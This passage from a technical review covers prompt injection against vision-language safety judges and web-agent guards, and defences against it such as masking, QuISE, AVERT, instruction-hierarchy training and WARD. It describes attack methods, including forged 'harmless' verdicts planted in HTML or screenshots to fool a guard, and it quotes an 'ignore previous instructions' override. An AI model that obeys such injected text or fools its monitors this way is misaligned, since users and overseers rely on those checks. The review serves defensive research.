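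The hardest case is a command that looks completely ordinary. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* used pop-ups that asked the agent to sign in or confirm that it was human, with a button that led to the attacker's page or started a download. The destination was in the HTML but not on screen. An agent that saw only screenshots completed the attacker's goal in 92.0% of runs without a guard and 91.5% with one of the WARD guards. After the researchers retrained that guard on these pop-ups, no attack succeeded, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. For an agent that also received a list of page elements, they rose to 76.7%. The guard had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Comparing the command with the user's request doesn't solve this, because signing in may be a necessary step, so the judge would need to know where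 the button leads.

### Text aimed at the judge

The commands in Mind2Web-Injection are written for the agent, and nothing on the page is meant to change the judge's verdict. The judge only has to notice the commands, so GPT-5.6-luna's 72% recall measures detection. It is weak evidence of how the model would respond to text written to make it answer "aligned".

A model that can detect an injected instruction may still follow it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice, asking them once to look for injections and once to do the user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same injection in the other run. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. These runs used text versions of the pages. The results support using a separate judge for detection, but attackers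 can then target that judge too.

Cao and colleagues tested this second kind of attack on screenshots. They took pages that already contained an injection aimed at the agent and added text that imitated a finished "harmless" verdict in the guard's own output format. The table shows the recall of the larger WebAgentGuard model on five sets of attacks.

| Attacks | No text for the judge | Text in the screenshot | Text in the HTML |
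|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-Test | 85.2% | 67.7% | 22.9% |
| Popup | 76.1% | 64.8% | 54.8% |
| EIA | 84.7% | 79.8% | 26.8% |
| VPI-Bench | 78.1% | 65.4% | 51.3% |
| WASP | 58.3% | 46.4% | 37.6% |

Text in the screenshot lowered the guard's score by 5 to 18 percentage points. The smaller model's score fell by up to 26 points, though it rose by one point on WASP. In all ten comparisons, scores were lower when the text was in the HTML than when it was in the screenshot, probably because HTML text reaches the model as typed characters, in the same form as a real verdict.

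The guard's developers, several of whom also worked on *WARD*, had earlier found almost no weakness. They added text to the HTML that openly ordered the guard to ignore previous instructions and return a negative verdict. Recall on VPI-Bench rose from 86% and 88% for the two model sizes to 100% for both. On EIA, it rose in three of four tests and fell by less than four points in the other. They suggest that such an order is itself a strong sign of an attack. A forged verdict contains no order, so a guard that has learned to treat commands as signs of an attack may still accept it. Testing a judge with one familiar phrase can make it look much safer than it is.

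Some judges work without an agent, so the judge is the attacker's only target. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) studies hidden instructions aimed at language models that decide whether a website is phishing. It reports that making strong models more resistant to these instructions did little harm to their verdicts on legitimate but unfamiliar sites, while weaker models had more trouble telling an injected instruction from a harmless oddity on the page.

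## Can warnings, text removal or second checks protect a judge already trained?

Operators who rent a commercial judge usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, edit the image before sending it to the judge, or add checks.

### Telling the judge to disregard the text

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the prompt. Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial or stylistic changes that don't affect how well the picture matches the instruction. They also tried asking the model to reason step by step. The table shows average scores out of 5 across four of FRAME's five categories, before and after they wrote the generation instruction on the picture.

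| Prompt | Clean | With the instruction written on the image | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 | 1.44 | 5.8% |
| With the warning | 1.27 | 1.34 | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 1.72 | 1.83 | 6.0% |

The three rises are nearly the same. This is a fairly weak test of warnings, because the overlay had little effect on GPT-4.1-mini even without one, and the team did not try the warning on the LLaVA judges, whose scores rose much more. The warning also doesn't mention text or specify what counts as superficial, so it gives a judge that treats a caption as information about the picture no reason to class it as superficial.

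Any warning has this problem. To disregard only the false captions, the judge would already need to know which ones are false, and a warning to disregard all text would also apply to threats and slurs.

Warnings seem to work better against commands, which a judge can recognise by their form. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested images whose text tried to make an agent use a tool the attacker chose. A system prompt that told the model to treat text in images as data cut the attack success rate from 85% to 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 47% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 47% to 36% for GPT-5.5.

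Lu and colleagues tested an existing method against misleading labels. The method makes a VLM inspect the image for suspicious text or logos before it answers. Across four VLMs, it corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors that the attacks had caused, and it introduced errors in 2% to 13% of the answers that had been right despite the attack. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they can be compared only loosely, but the results fit the idea that warnings help more against instructions than against false evidence.

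A judge told to ignore something also won't necessarily give the verdict it would have given without it. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 VLM judges whether phrases in 200 sentences were literal or figurative, and told them to ignore the accompanying picture. Adding a picture still changed about 20% of the labels. When labels differed between a matching and a misleading picture, most of the differences were not toward the meaning the misleading picture showed, and overall agreement with human annotators barely changed. The pictures had no overlaid text, so this is only indirect evidence about captions.

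### Finding the text and masking it

An operator can remove the words instead of asking the judge to ignore them. OCR software finds the text and draws a box around each piece. Other software then fills the boxes with the surrounding colour or a plausible guess at what was behind the letters. With the words gone, neither a false caption nor a command can influence the judge. Unlike Dyslexify, which switches off the attention heads that process text in CLIP, this masking works with any judge.

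Masking only protects against text that the OCR software finds. The software can miss faint lettering, unfamiliar scripts and words built into a scene. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) studies attacks on the OCR models, using changes too small for a human reader to notice. Du and colleagues run OCR on both a screenshot and a reversed copy of it, which in one example recovered instructions concealed in the original. Their detector takes 1.81 seconds per screenshot on average, nearly all of it spent reversing and reading the image.

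Processing the whole image avoids the need to find the text, but the results vary widely. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues halved each image's resolution and enlarged it again, ASR fell from 47% to 4% for GPT-5.5 but only from 85% to 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shrinking the image made overlays more successful against the authenticity judges of Lee, Kim and Lee.

The more serious objection to masking is that the text may be what makes an image harmful. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, most of the hateful memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, and in almost all the others the hate is in the caption. Masking would remove the offence from nearly all of these memes, so even a perfect judge would pass the masked versions.

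*Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes and replaces text in hateful memes to make them harmless. This is useful if the platform publishes the edited version, but if only the judge receives it, users still see the original.

### Replacing only the text that affects the answer

QuISE, which Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to keep useful text. It works as follows:

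1. The VLM answers the question about the original image.
2. The VLM reads the text in the image, and OCR software supplies its position.
3. The VLM selects the text that could affect its answer.
4. For each selected piece, the VLM approves two replacement words with different meanings, both irrelevant to the question and to the rest of the picture.
5. Editing software makes two new images, one with each set of replacements, and the VLM answers the question about both.
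6. If the two new answers are valid and agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it keeps the original one.

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images with each of four VLMs. In the table, "errors corrected" is the share of attack-caused errors that QuISE fixed, and "answers spoiled" is the share of correct answers on attacked images that it made wrong.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | With QuISE | Errors corrected | Answers spoiled |
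|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

More than half of these images, and most of the improvement, come from one collection in which a VLM devised the misleading text. On SCAM's photographs of handwritten notes, GPT-4.1-mini was already right 99.1% of the time, so QuISE could add only about half a percentage point.

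On clean images where the question didn't depend on text, QuISE turned no correct answers into wrong ones in 9,006 attempts. It did worse when the model had to read, with Qwen2.5-VL keeping 80.49% of its usual score on two tests of 500 questions each. Deleting the selected text preserved 37 to 42 percentage points less of the usual score than QuISE did on the three open models. Deletion was only 0.9 to 2.5 points more accurate than QuISE on attacked images.

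The agreement rule explains most of this advantage. If a question asks for the name on a shop sign and the name is missing from both edited images, the model will often give two different answers, and QuISE then falls back on the original. With one edited image and no agreement check, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 40.46% of its score.

A safety verdict, however, has only two values, so two wrong answers can easily agree. Suppose an operator uses QuISE with a judge that correctly calls a meme hateful. The caption affects the verdict, so QuISE selects it and replaces it with irrelevant words in two copies of the meme. Both copies are now harmless, so the judge answers "not hateful" twice, and QuISE overrules the correct verdict because the two answers agree. Lu and colleagues did not test safety judges, so this failure is a prediction from the rule.

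One remedy would be to block an image if the judge flags either the original or an edited version. The hateful meme would stay blocked because the judge flagged the original, and a violent picture with a reassuring caption might be caught once the caption was removed. A harmless picture with alarming text would also stay blocked, so this doesn't protect against someone who wants to discredit an image.

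Lu and colleagues report no running time. Judging from its steps, QuISE sends the VLM at least six requests for each image it edits, and also runs OCR and editing software. This would be expensive for a platform that checks every upload.

### Erasing unusual values inside the model

*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal processing instead of the image. In an attention head, each token has a value vector, which holds the information that other tokens copy from it. The researchers found that images altered to force a particular answer push these vectors in unusual directions. Their method compares the outputs of every attention head with averages from 273 clean images to find the directions in which the new image deviates most.

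Erasing those directions for every image would also remove useful information, so AVERT first runs two tests on the model's answer. One measures how much the answer depends on the unusual directions. If ℓ is the log-probability of a token in the answer and ℓ′ is its log-probability after the erasure, the score is the average of

ℓ − ℓ′

over the three tokens with the largest drops. For Qwen2-VL, AVERT raises an alarm at 3.59, which means that the tokens became about 36 times less likely on average (e^3.59). In one example, an attacked street scene made the model describe zebras, and the score was 5.91, or about 370 times less likely.

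The other test checks whether the answer would still be likely if the user had asked something unrelated, such as a simple sum. If an attack forces the model to describe zebras, that description stays likely whatever the user asks. If either test flags a problem, the model answers again with the unusual directions erased.

Without a defence, the four VLMs in the main tests gave the attacker's answer 86% to 90% of the time. AVERT cut this to at most 0.6%, and the models kept at least 96% of their average performance on ordinary tasks. In the development data, AVERT raised a false alarm on about 5% of clean answers. It took 2.13 times as long as the undefended model, and it needs access to the model's internals, so customers can't add it to a commercial judge.

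All the attacks in these tests used computed pixel changes, either across the whole picture or in a small patch. None used readable text, so the 0.6% figure doesn't apply to captions or written commands. AVERT may not catch those, because its 273 clean images include street signs, documents and charts, so the method treats ordinary lettering as normal. And if a false caption leads a judge to rate a picture as safe, the verdict still answers the judge's question, so it could pass the test with unrelated questions as a genuine answer.

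AVERT at least leaves the caption on a hateful meme in place, so the judge can usually still read it. After a false alarm, however, the judge answers again with some of the visual information missing, which can make it worse at reading text. With AVERT, Qwen2.5-VL's score on a text-recognition test fell from 86.1 to 76.8.

Stopping a forced answer doesn't guarantee a correct one either. After AVERT, the four models answered the user's question properly on only 60% to 70% of the attacked images. Similarly, a safety judge could be freed from a forced "safe" and still get the verdict wrong.

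### Judging the picture and the text separately

Another approach is to give the picture and its text to separate judges. One judge receives the picture with its text masked, the other receives only the OCR transcript, and the operator compares their verdicts. A reassuring caption can't influence the picture judge as long as the OCR software found the caption.

| Picture without text | Transcript | Likely explanation | How this could be wrong |
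|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The image is harmless | The harm comes from the combination |
| Unsafe | Safe | The picture is harmful, perhaps with a reassuring caption | The text gives a legitimate context, such as a medical lesson |
| Safe | Unsafe | The text contains a threat or slur | The text quotes abuse to condemn it, or someone added it to get the picture blocked |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Both parts are harmful | The image reports or warns about the harm |

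When the two judges disagree, a human reviewer knows which images to check. But both judges can pass a harmful image if the harm comes from combining the text with the picture. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* gives the example of a caption with the word "blast", which is harmless over a picture of friends at a concert but becomes a racist joke about explosions over a man in traditional clothing. If one judge saw only the caption and the other only the picture, they would pass both versions.

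In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, about four out of five hateful memes are hateful only when the image and text are combined. Judges that checked the image and text separately would therefore catch only about a fifth of the hateful memes, even if each judge were perfect. Facebook deliberately included many of these combinations, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) shows the same limit with typed requests. Each group of four test cases combines a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to observe and a request to act, and only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A judge given only the picture can't distinguish the two requests, so it can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. A simple classifier that used a VLM's internal vectors for both the scene and the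 request ranked it first in 95.8% of the groups.

A third judge that receives the whole image could cover these cases, but it may still miss some of them. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on pictures and captions that were harmful only in combination. The models understood each part but often failed to work out the harm. The third judge would also be vulnerable to the original attack, so its "safe" verdict shouldn't overrule an "unsafe" verdict from another judge.

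Using one model for all the stages makes the separation less complete. *MPIDetector* (2026) has a VLM first examine an image's appearance without interpreting its text, then read the text, and finally check whether the two fit together. The first stage depends on the VLM ignoring the text, which is much less certain than removing the words.

### Commands in the transcript

The transcript judge can be more vulnerable to commands in an image than a judge that sees the image itself, because OCR turns the commands into typed text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* by giving Qwen3-VL-8B documents containing commands to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format. The system prompt said that the documents were untrusted. The model followed 1.11% of the commands when given images of the pages, 41.80% when given OCR transcripts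 of the same pages, and 70.96% when given the original text.

The model could often copy out the commands in the images correctly, so unreadable text doesn't explain the low rate. Converting an image to text can therefore make a command much more effective, even when the OCR software makes mistakes.

Images gave far less protection against a command to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase, which is closer to what someone attacking a judge wants. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed it 77.96% of the time from images and 98.73% from typed text. The other five models obeyed it from images about 1% of the time or less. An operator would need to test their own judge before deciding whether text is safer typed or as an image.

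How the operator presents a transcript also matters. Chen, Tsai and colleagues gave three VLMs a transcript alongside the image and measured how often the tool-use attacks succeeded.

| Added to the image and the user's request | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Transcript with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
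| Full transcript between two notices that it is untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Clear labels did more than filtering alone, which is encouraging because they take almost no effort to add. But the attacks were commands to agents, and the comparison includes no false-alarm rate. An "untrusted" label may also suit a safety judge poorly, because the judge has to take written threats seriously while ignoring written orders. When the text is on a screen, the transcript judge also needs the user's request because, as Lee and Choi point out, the on-screen text alone can't show whether a command diverts the agent from that request.

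### Attackers who know about the defence

Of these defences, only AVERT has results against attackers who designed their images to defeat it. Nguyen and colleagues tried two strategies on Qwen2-VL. In the first, the attacker looked for pixel changes that would still work after the erasure. In the second, the attacker also tried to avoid setting off either alarm. Each image had to work either for many questions or for only one.

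| Attacker's strategy | Many questions: ASR without AVERT | With AVERT | One question: ASR without AVERT | With AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive the erasure | 84.4% | 25.8% | 75.0% | 22.9% |
| Survive the erasure and avoid the alarms | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 14.6% |

Avoiding the alarms made the attack much weaker, which counts in AVERT's favour. But an attacker can choose the better strategy, so the relevant figures are 25.8% and 22.9%, compared with an average of 0.6% for this model when attackers did not know about the defence. The samples are small, with 12 images for the many-question test and 48 for the other.

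The results for the other methods are probably optimistic in the same way. Chen, Tsai and colleagues designed their images against undefended models, then added the defences, and say they did not adapt the attacks. Lu and colleagues report no test of QuISE against an attacker who knows how it works. QuISE returns the original answer whenever it fails to find the text, so an obvious attack would be to use faint or disguised lettering.

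An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can still try several wordings. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, commands to add a marker succeeded less often in images than in typed text when the attacker had one attempt. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was 37 percentage points with one attempt and 3 points with eight.

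## Can training make a judge ignore instructions in what it evaluates?

An operator who can retrain a judge can try to change how it treats the item under review, instead of cleaning the item first. The difficulty is that a prompted judge works only because it follows instructions. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function

R = P(X, C)

where X is the item or items to evaluate, C is the evaluation context (the task instructions, the criteria and any examples) and R is the score or verdict. The formula keeps X and C apart, but the model receives both as one sequence. Training has to teach it to obey C and never X, while still reading X closely enough to judge it.

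### Why a judge can follow a simpler rule

An assistant can't ignore every instruction in a document. If a user asks it to fill in a form, it has to follow the instructions printed there. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, therefore makes obedience conditional. It ranks the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and content from tools such as web search last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that serves the same goals as those above it (an "aligned" instruction) and ignore one that opposes those goals or has nothing to do with them (a "misaligned" one). Wallace and colleagues note that a model could resist injections by never following lower-ranked instructions, but this would greatly damage its usefulness.

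Closed tasks are an exception. When a developer asks for a summary of a text, the model should summarise the text whatever it contains, so Wallace and colleagues argue that such tasks have no aligned instructions. Judging an image against a policy is also a closed task. Words in the image may be a threat, a joke or a lie, but the judge should never treat them as instructions for its answer. A judge of screenshots has to understand a command to compare it with the user's request, but it never needs to carry the command out.

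The assistant's rule can actually give the wrong result for a judge. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's current version formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the role ranked i. Going from the highest rank to the lowest,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

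so the model follows a lower-ranked instruction whenever it is compatible with everything above it. Suppose an operator asks for one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and the image contains a command to answer "safe". If the operator's instruction only fixes the format, the two sets overlap and the rule tells the model to obey the image. If the instruction also requires the correct verdict and the picture plainly breaks the policy, only "unsafe" is left and the command fails. In a borderline case, where both verdicts are defensible, the command could still decide the outcome. A judge needs the closed-task rule, under which the item never contributes a constraint.

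### How hierarchy training builds its examples

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of aligned and misaligned instructions. For the aligned examples, a model wrote a compound request, such as one for a poem of a certain length in Spanish, and split it into parts. The team placed the parts at different ranks and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the misaligned examples, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

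The examples for closed tasks are the closest to judging. In one, the system message asks for the main verbs in some sentences, and the input contains a command to become a greeting bot. The correct answer lists the verbs in the command. To produce such answers in bulk, the team added a warning that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to check the answers and discarded those where the injection had worked. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the warning, so that it would behave as if the warning were always there.

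This training improved defence against attempts to extract the system message by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks, which the training data did not include, by more than 30%. The model also became more likely to ignore or refuse harmless requests. These results are for GPT-3.5, used as an assistant that handled typed text. That model is now obsolete, but later work still uses the same basic method.

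### Markers and preference pairs

Other researchers have tried to make the boundary between instructions and data easier for the model to detect. Attackers can also type ordinary markers, such as a heading made of hash signs. *StruQ* (2024) replaces these markers with reserved tokens, which typed text cannot produce, and filters imitations out of the data. It then fine-tunes the model on examples that include injected instructions, to teach it to respond only to the instruction part. In its tests, reserved tokens gave strong security without making the model less useful.

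Words in an image can't forge a reserved token either, because the image network turns them into vectors rather than text tokens. A VLM therefore already has a separate channel for pictures, but commands in pictures still influence it. The useful part of this approach for a visual judge would have to be the training, since the markers add little to the separation that the image channel already provides.

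SecAlign, a 2025 method by two of the researchers behind StruQ and several others, trains on preference pairs. Each example has a prompt with an injected command, a preferred reply that answers the real instruction, and a rejected reply that obeys the injection. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation. If p and p₀ are the probabilities that the model gives a reply now and before training, the loss for one pair is

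L = −log σ(β·[log(p⁺/p₀⁺) − log(p⁻/p₀⁻)])

where + marks the preferred reply, − the rejected one, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how strongly the training pushes. As an invented example for a judge, take a violent picture with a command to call it safe. Before training, the judge answers "unsafe" with probability 0.4 and "safe" with 0.6. If training moves these to 0.8 and 0.2, the bracket is log 2 + log 3, or about 1.79, and with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15. Training on correct answers alone would raise the first probability, but the pair also tells the model which specific mistake to avoid.

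Two successors build or weight the pairs differently. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two text-processing instructions and runs a short program for each to produce an exactly correct reply, so no human or model has to write the replies. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks of instructions and weights the loss by the severity of a violation. A judge has less need for five ranks, but the weighting could be useful where passing a dangerous image is much worse than blocking a harmless one.

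### Rewards from code and a live attacker

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks the reply. The instruction might require a particular word or forbid revealing a PIN. The team kept the tasks easy so that a failure would nearly always mean the model had obeyed the wrong instruction. They didn't use another model as the grader because the model in training can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

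A second model, without safety training, writes a message to fill the empty slot. It tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, receives the grader's result and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The attacks therefore get harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improves. In one group of tasks, which closely resembles judging, GPT-5-Mini has to find a pattern in a message and answer in a strict format, such as naming whichever of seven listed cities the message mentions last.

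| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Success of human attackers who adapted their attempts | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, so the 11.7% figure comes from a fairly demanding test. Scores on science and mathematics tests barely changed. Chat quality fell, but that matters little for a judge.

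Training can also teach a crude shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, where refusing earns no reward. Without these examples, robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. The equivalent mistake for a safety judge would be to flag every image that contains an imperative sentence, so its training data would need to include harmless posters and warning signs.

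Guo and colleagues also tested a text judge. They gave the trained model the whole conversation, including the attack, and asked whether the reply had respected the hierarchy. Human attackers succeeded in 7.1% of tasks with this monitor and 11.7% without it. The gain is uncertain because the difference is about 12 tasks out of some 265 in each group, and the attackers made fewer attempts against the monitored system. Other additions, such as repeating the instruction after the untrusted text, helped the original model but did little for the trained one and sometimes made it worse. Operators therefore can't assume that a warning will help a model that has already had this training.

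### Does training on text carry over to pixels?

The hierarchy and preference methods above were developed on typed text. There is some reason to expect them to work on images, because a VLM's language model processes image vectors and typed words together. If it represents a command in an image similarly to a typed one, a rule learned from typed commands could apply to both. But hierarchy training assigns each message a rank, and an uploaded image normally arrives inside the user's message. The model may then give words in the image the user's rank, although a judge should give them no authority.

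Chen and Ghadiyaram provide indirect evidence by presenting the same wrong answers as typed text in the prompt and as text on the screen. Each cell gives the ASR for typed text, then for on-screen text, as a share of all attacked items.

| Model | MMA-Bench, what is seen | MMA-Bench, what is heard | WorldSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 58.69% / 50.34% | 72.31% / 46.17% | 76.90% / 73.22% |
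| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.91% / 5.80% | 2.82% / 10.23% | 36.64% / 49.82% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.76% / 2.60% | 3.36% / 12.21% | 53.82% / 56.72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76% / 1.53% | 1.22% / 2.60% | 46.56% / 41.01% |

For the Gemini models, on-screen text worked more often than typed text in eight of nine comparisons. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed typed text on 3.36% of questions about sound and on-screen text on 12.21%. These models seem to resist a false statement less well when it appears on screen than when it is typed in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B showed the opposite pattern. The models answered questions as assistants, and the text made claims instead of giving instructions, so the comparison doesn't test hierarchy training itself.

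In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed commands less often when they appeared in page images than when they were typed. But the model was tested as an assistant, not a judge, and the result doesn't show whether the resistance came from training on text, from training on images, or simply because models follow instructions in images less readily in general. The very low attack success rates reported for Anthropic's recent browser agents also don't isolate the effect of training on screenshots.

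The evidence is too weak for an operator to assume that a judge trained only on typed attacks will also resist written commands in images.

### Guards trained on screenshots

Developers can avoid the problem by training on images directly. Chen and colleagues did this for WebAgentGuard, which judges whether a web page contains an injection. GPT-5 wrote web pages on 164 topics in 230 design styles, and the team inserted commands at random positions in the code of some pages. The commands were also visible in the screenshots, so the guard learned from the code and the screenshots together. GPT-5 also wrote step-by-step reasoning for each training example, and the team removed examples whose reasoning gave away the answer or reached the wrong one.

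They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 1,921 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning on 3,454 more. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict in the required format and 0 otherwise. The table shows the guard's recall on the attacks in VPI-Bench, which were not in its training data.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.52% | 42.16% |
| Worked examples only | 84.97% | 84.31% |
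| Reinforcement learning only | 73.53% | 42.16% |
| Both | 85.95% | 87.58% |

Most of the gain came from fewer than 2,000 worked examples. Reinforcement learning alone didn't improve the larger model because its replies didn't follow the required format and so never received a reward. In some of the remaining failures, the guard identified the injection early in its reasoning but then lost track of it and declared the page harmless.

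WebAgentGuard was trained to detect commands aimed at the agent but not text aimed at the guard itself, and forged verdicts on the page later lowered its recall considerably. Cao and colleagues added training against such text to their guard, WARD, in three stages. The first stage used about 177,600 examples, roughly half of them harmless. Many of the harmless pages also had text inserted in the same kinds of pop-up, banner or comment as the attacks, which makes the guard less likely to flag a page for its layout. The second stage used 10,500 harmless pages and 10,500 attacked pages with extra text aimed at the guard. That text was in the HTML for a third of the attacked pages, in the screenshot for another third, and in both for the rest. In the third stage, an attacking model rewrote its injections based on what had fooled the guard before, and the guard was trained on the ones that succeeded.

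The test used forged verdicts absent from the training data. The table gives the recall of both sizes of WARD, 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, without the second stage.

| Attacks | Forged verdict in screenshot, 0.8B | Same, 2B | In screenshot and HTML, 0.8B | Same, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-Test | 97.7% | 96.7% | 93.2% | 88.7% |
| Popup | 70.9% | 72.6% | 39.3% | 28.5% |
| EIA | 100% | 99.4% | 82.6% | 25.8% |
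| VPI-Bench | 90.2% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 17.3% |
| WASP | 86.9% | 70.2% | 63.1% | 46.4% |

The finished guards detected 100% in all of these tests, and also when the forged verdict was only in the HTML. This is the best direct evidence that training can stop a visual judge from following text addressed to it, because the tests were run on judges and included text in images, and the change was large. It doesn't show that training on text alone transfers to images, because the guard-directed examples covered both.

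The perfect scores have a simpler explanation than a general ability to ignore instructions in the item. An ordinary web page would not normally contain a verdict in the guard's own output format, so the guard can treat any such verdict as proof of an attack. That works well on the web, where the correct response to an attacked page is to flag it. But an image moderator trained this way might let a vandal get a harmless picture blocked by writing a verdict on it. To avoid this, the moderator would need training examples in which the text addresses the judge and the correct verdict is still "safe".

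WARD also resisted attackers that adapted. The attacking model succeeded in about 3% to 6% of cases when it had up to ten attempts per case, and in close to none when it had five. In a separate set of typed attacks on tasks such as summarising and writing code, the two guards let through about 3% on average, compared with 46% to 92% for three other defences. Running WARD beside an agent reduced the agent's performance on ordinary web tasks by only 0.25% to 0.37%, compared with 7.88% for the larger WebAgentGuard. These figures do not measure how well the guards read images for other purposes.

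### Does a fixed output format help?

Restricting a guard's output to "safe" or "unsafe" prevents it from carrying out unrelated commands, such as one to write a poem, but someone attacking a judge wants one of those two answers, which the guard can still give. Attackers can also imitate a published output format, as in the forged verdicts that misled WebAgentGuard and the partly trained WARD models.

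Training for the task seems to improve detection. Cao and colleagues compared their trained guards with prompted general models on pages without forged verdicts. Half of the pages in WARD-Test are harmless, so the false-alarm rates below can be calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Judge | Recall, WARD-Test | False alarms, WARD-Test | Recall, VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, 0.8B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 100% |
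| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 3.8% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 16.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 5.1% | 85.0% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8B | 85.2% | 1.3% | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A guard's training evidently matters far more than the format of its answer. A very small trained guard beat all three general models in the table, while WebAgentGuard caught fewer attacks than any of them. Llama Guard 3 Vision also has a fixed format but caught nothing, presumably because its categories of harm don't include injected commands. However, it caught 69% of the VPI-Bench attacks in tests by WebAgentGuard's developers, which suggests that results for a guard used outside its purpose depend heavily on the set-up.

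The comparison is similar for ordinary safety verdicts. Chi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless prompts, while GPT-4o wrongly flagged 48.5%. However, GPT-4o also caught more of the harmful prompts (84.3% against 62.3%). Some of GPT-4o's false alarms were requests it refused to classify, which the team counted as "unsafe".

None of these figures measures resistance to text aimed at the judge, and the forged-verdict test did not include a prompted general model. The nearest comparison comes from the authenticity experiments, where an overlaid instruction overturned a larger share of correct verdicts on fakes for two specialised detectors than for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5. The commercial models are surely much more capable overall, so the format may not explain the gap. Still, there is no evidence here that specialised detectors resist better unless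 their training includes such attacks.

AlignSentinel classifies inputs using a language model's attention instead of its written answers. Jia and colleagues pass the input and the higher-ranked instruction through the model and record how strongly each input token attends to each instruction token, for every attention head in every layer. A small classifier then labels the input as misaligned, aligned or containing no instruction. Misaligned inputs tend to attend less to the higher-ranked instruction. The better of two versions processes the measurements for each pair of tokens before averaging, which preserves local irregularities that immediate averaging would lose.

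Using three classes also worked better than separating misaligned inputs from the rest. Aligned and misaligned commands can have nearly the same wording, and the extra class makes the classifier learn what distinguishes them. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the better version missed about 2% of attacks in tool responses and flagged about 1% of harmless ones. On a different benchmark with unfamiliar instructions, it missed 4% to 10% of conflicts in direct user prompts, depending on the language model. When attackers optimised their text against the detector, it missed slightly more attacks, but the attacks worked much less often.

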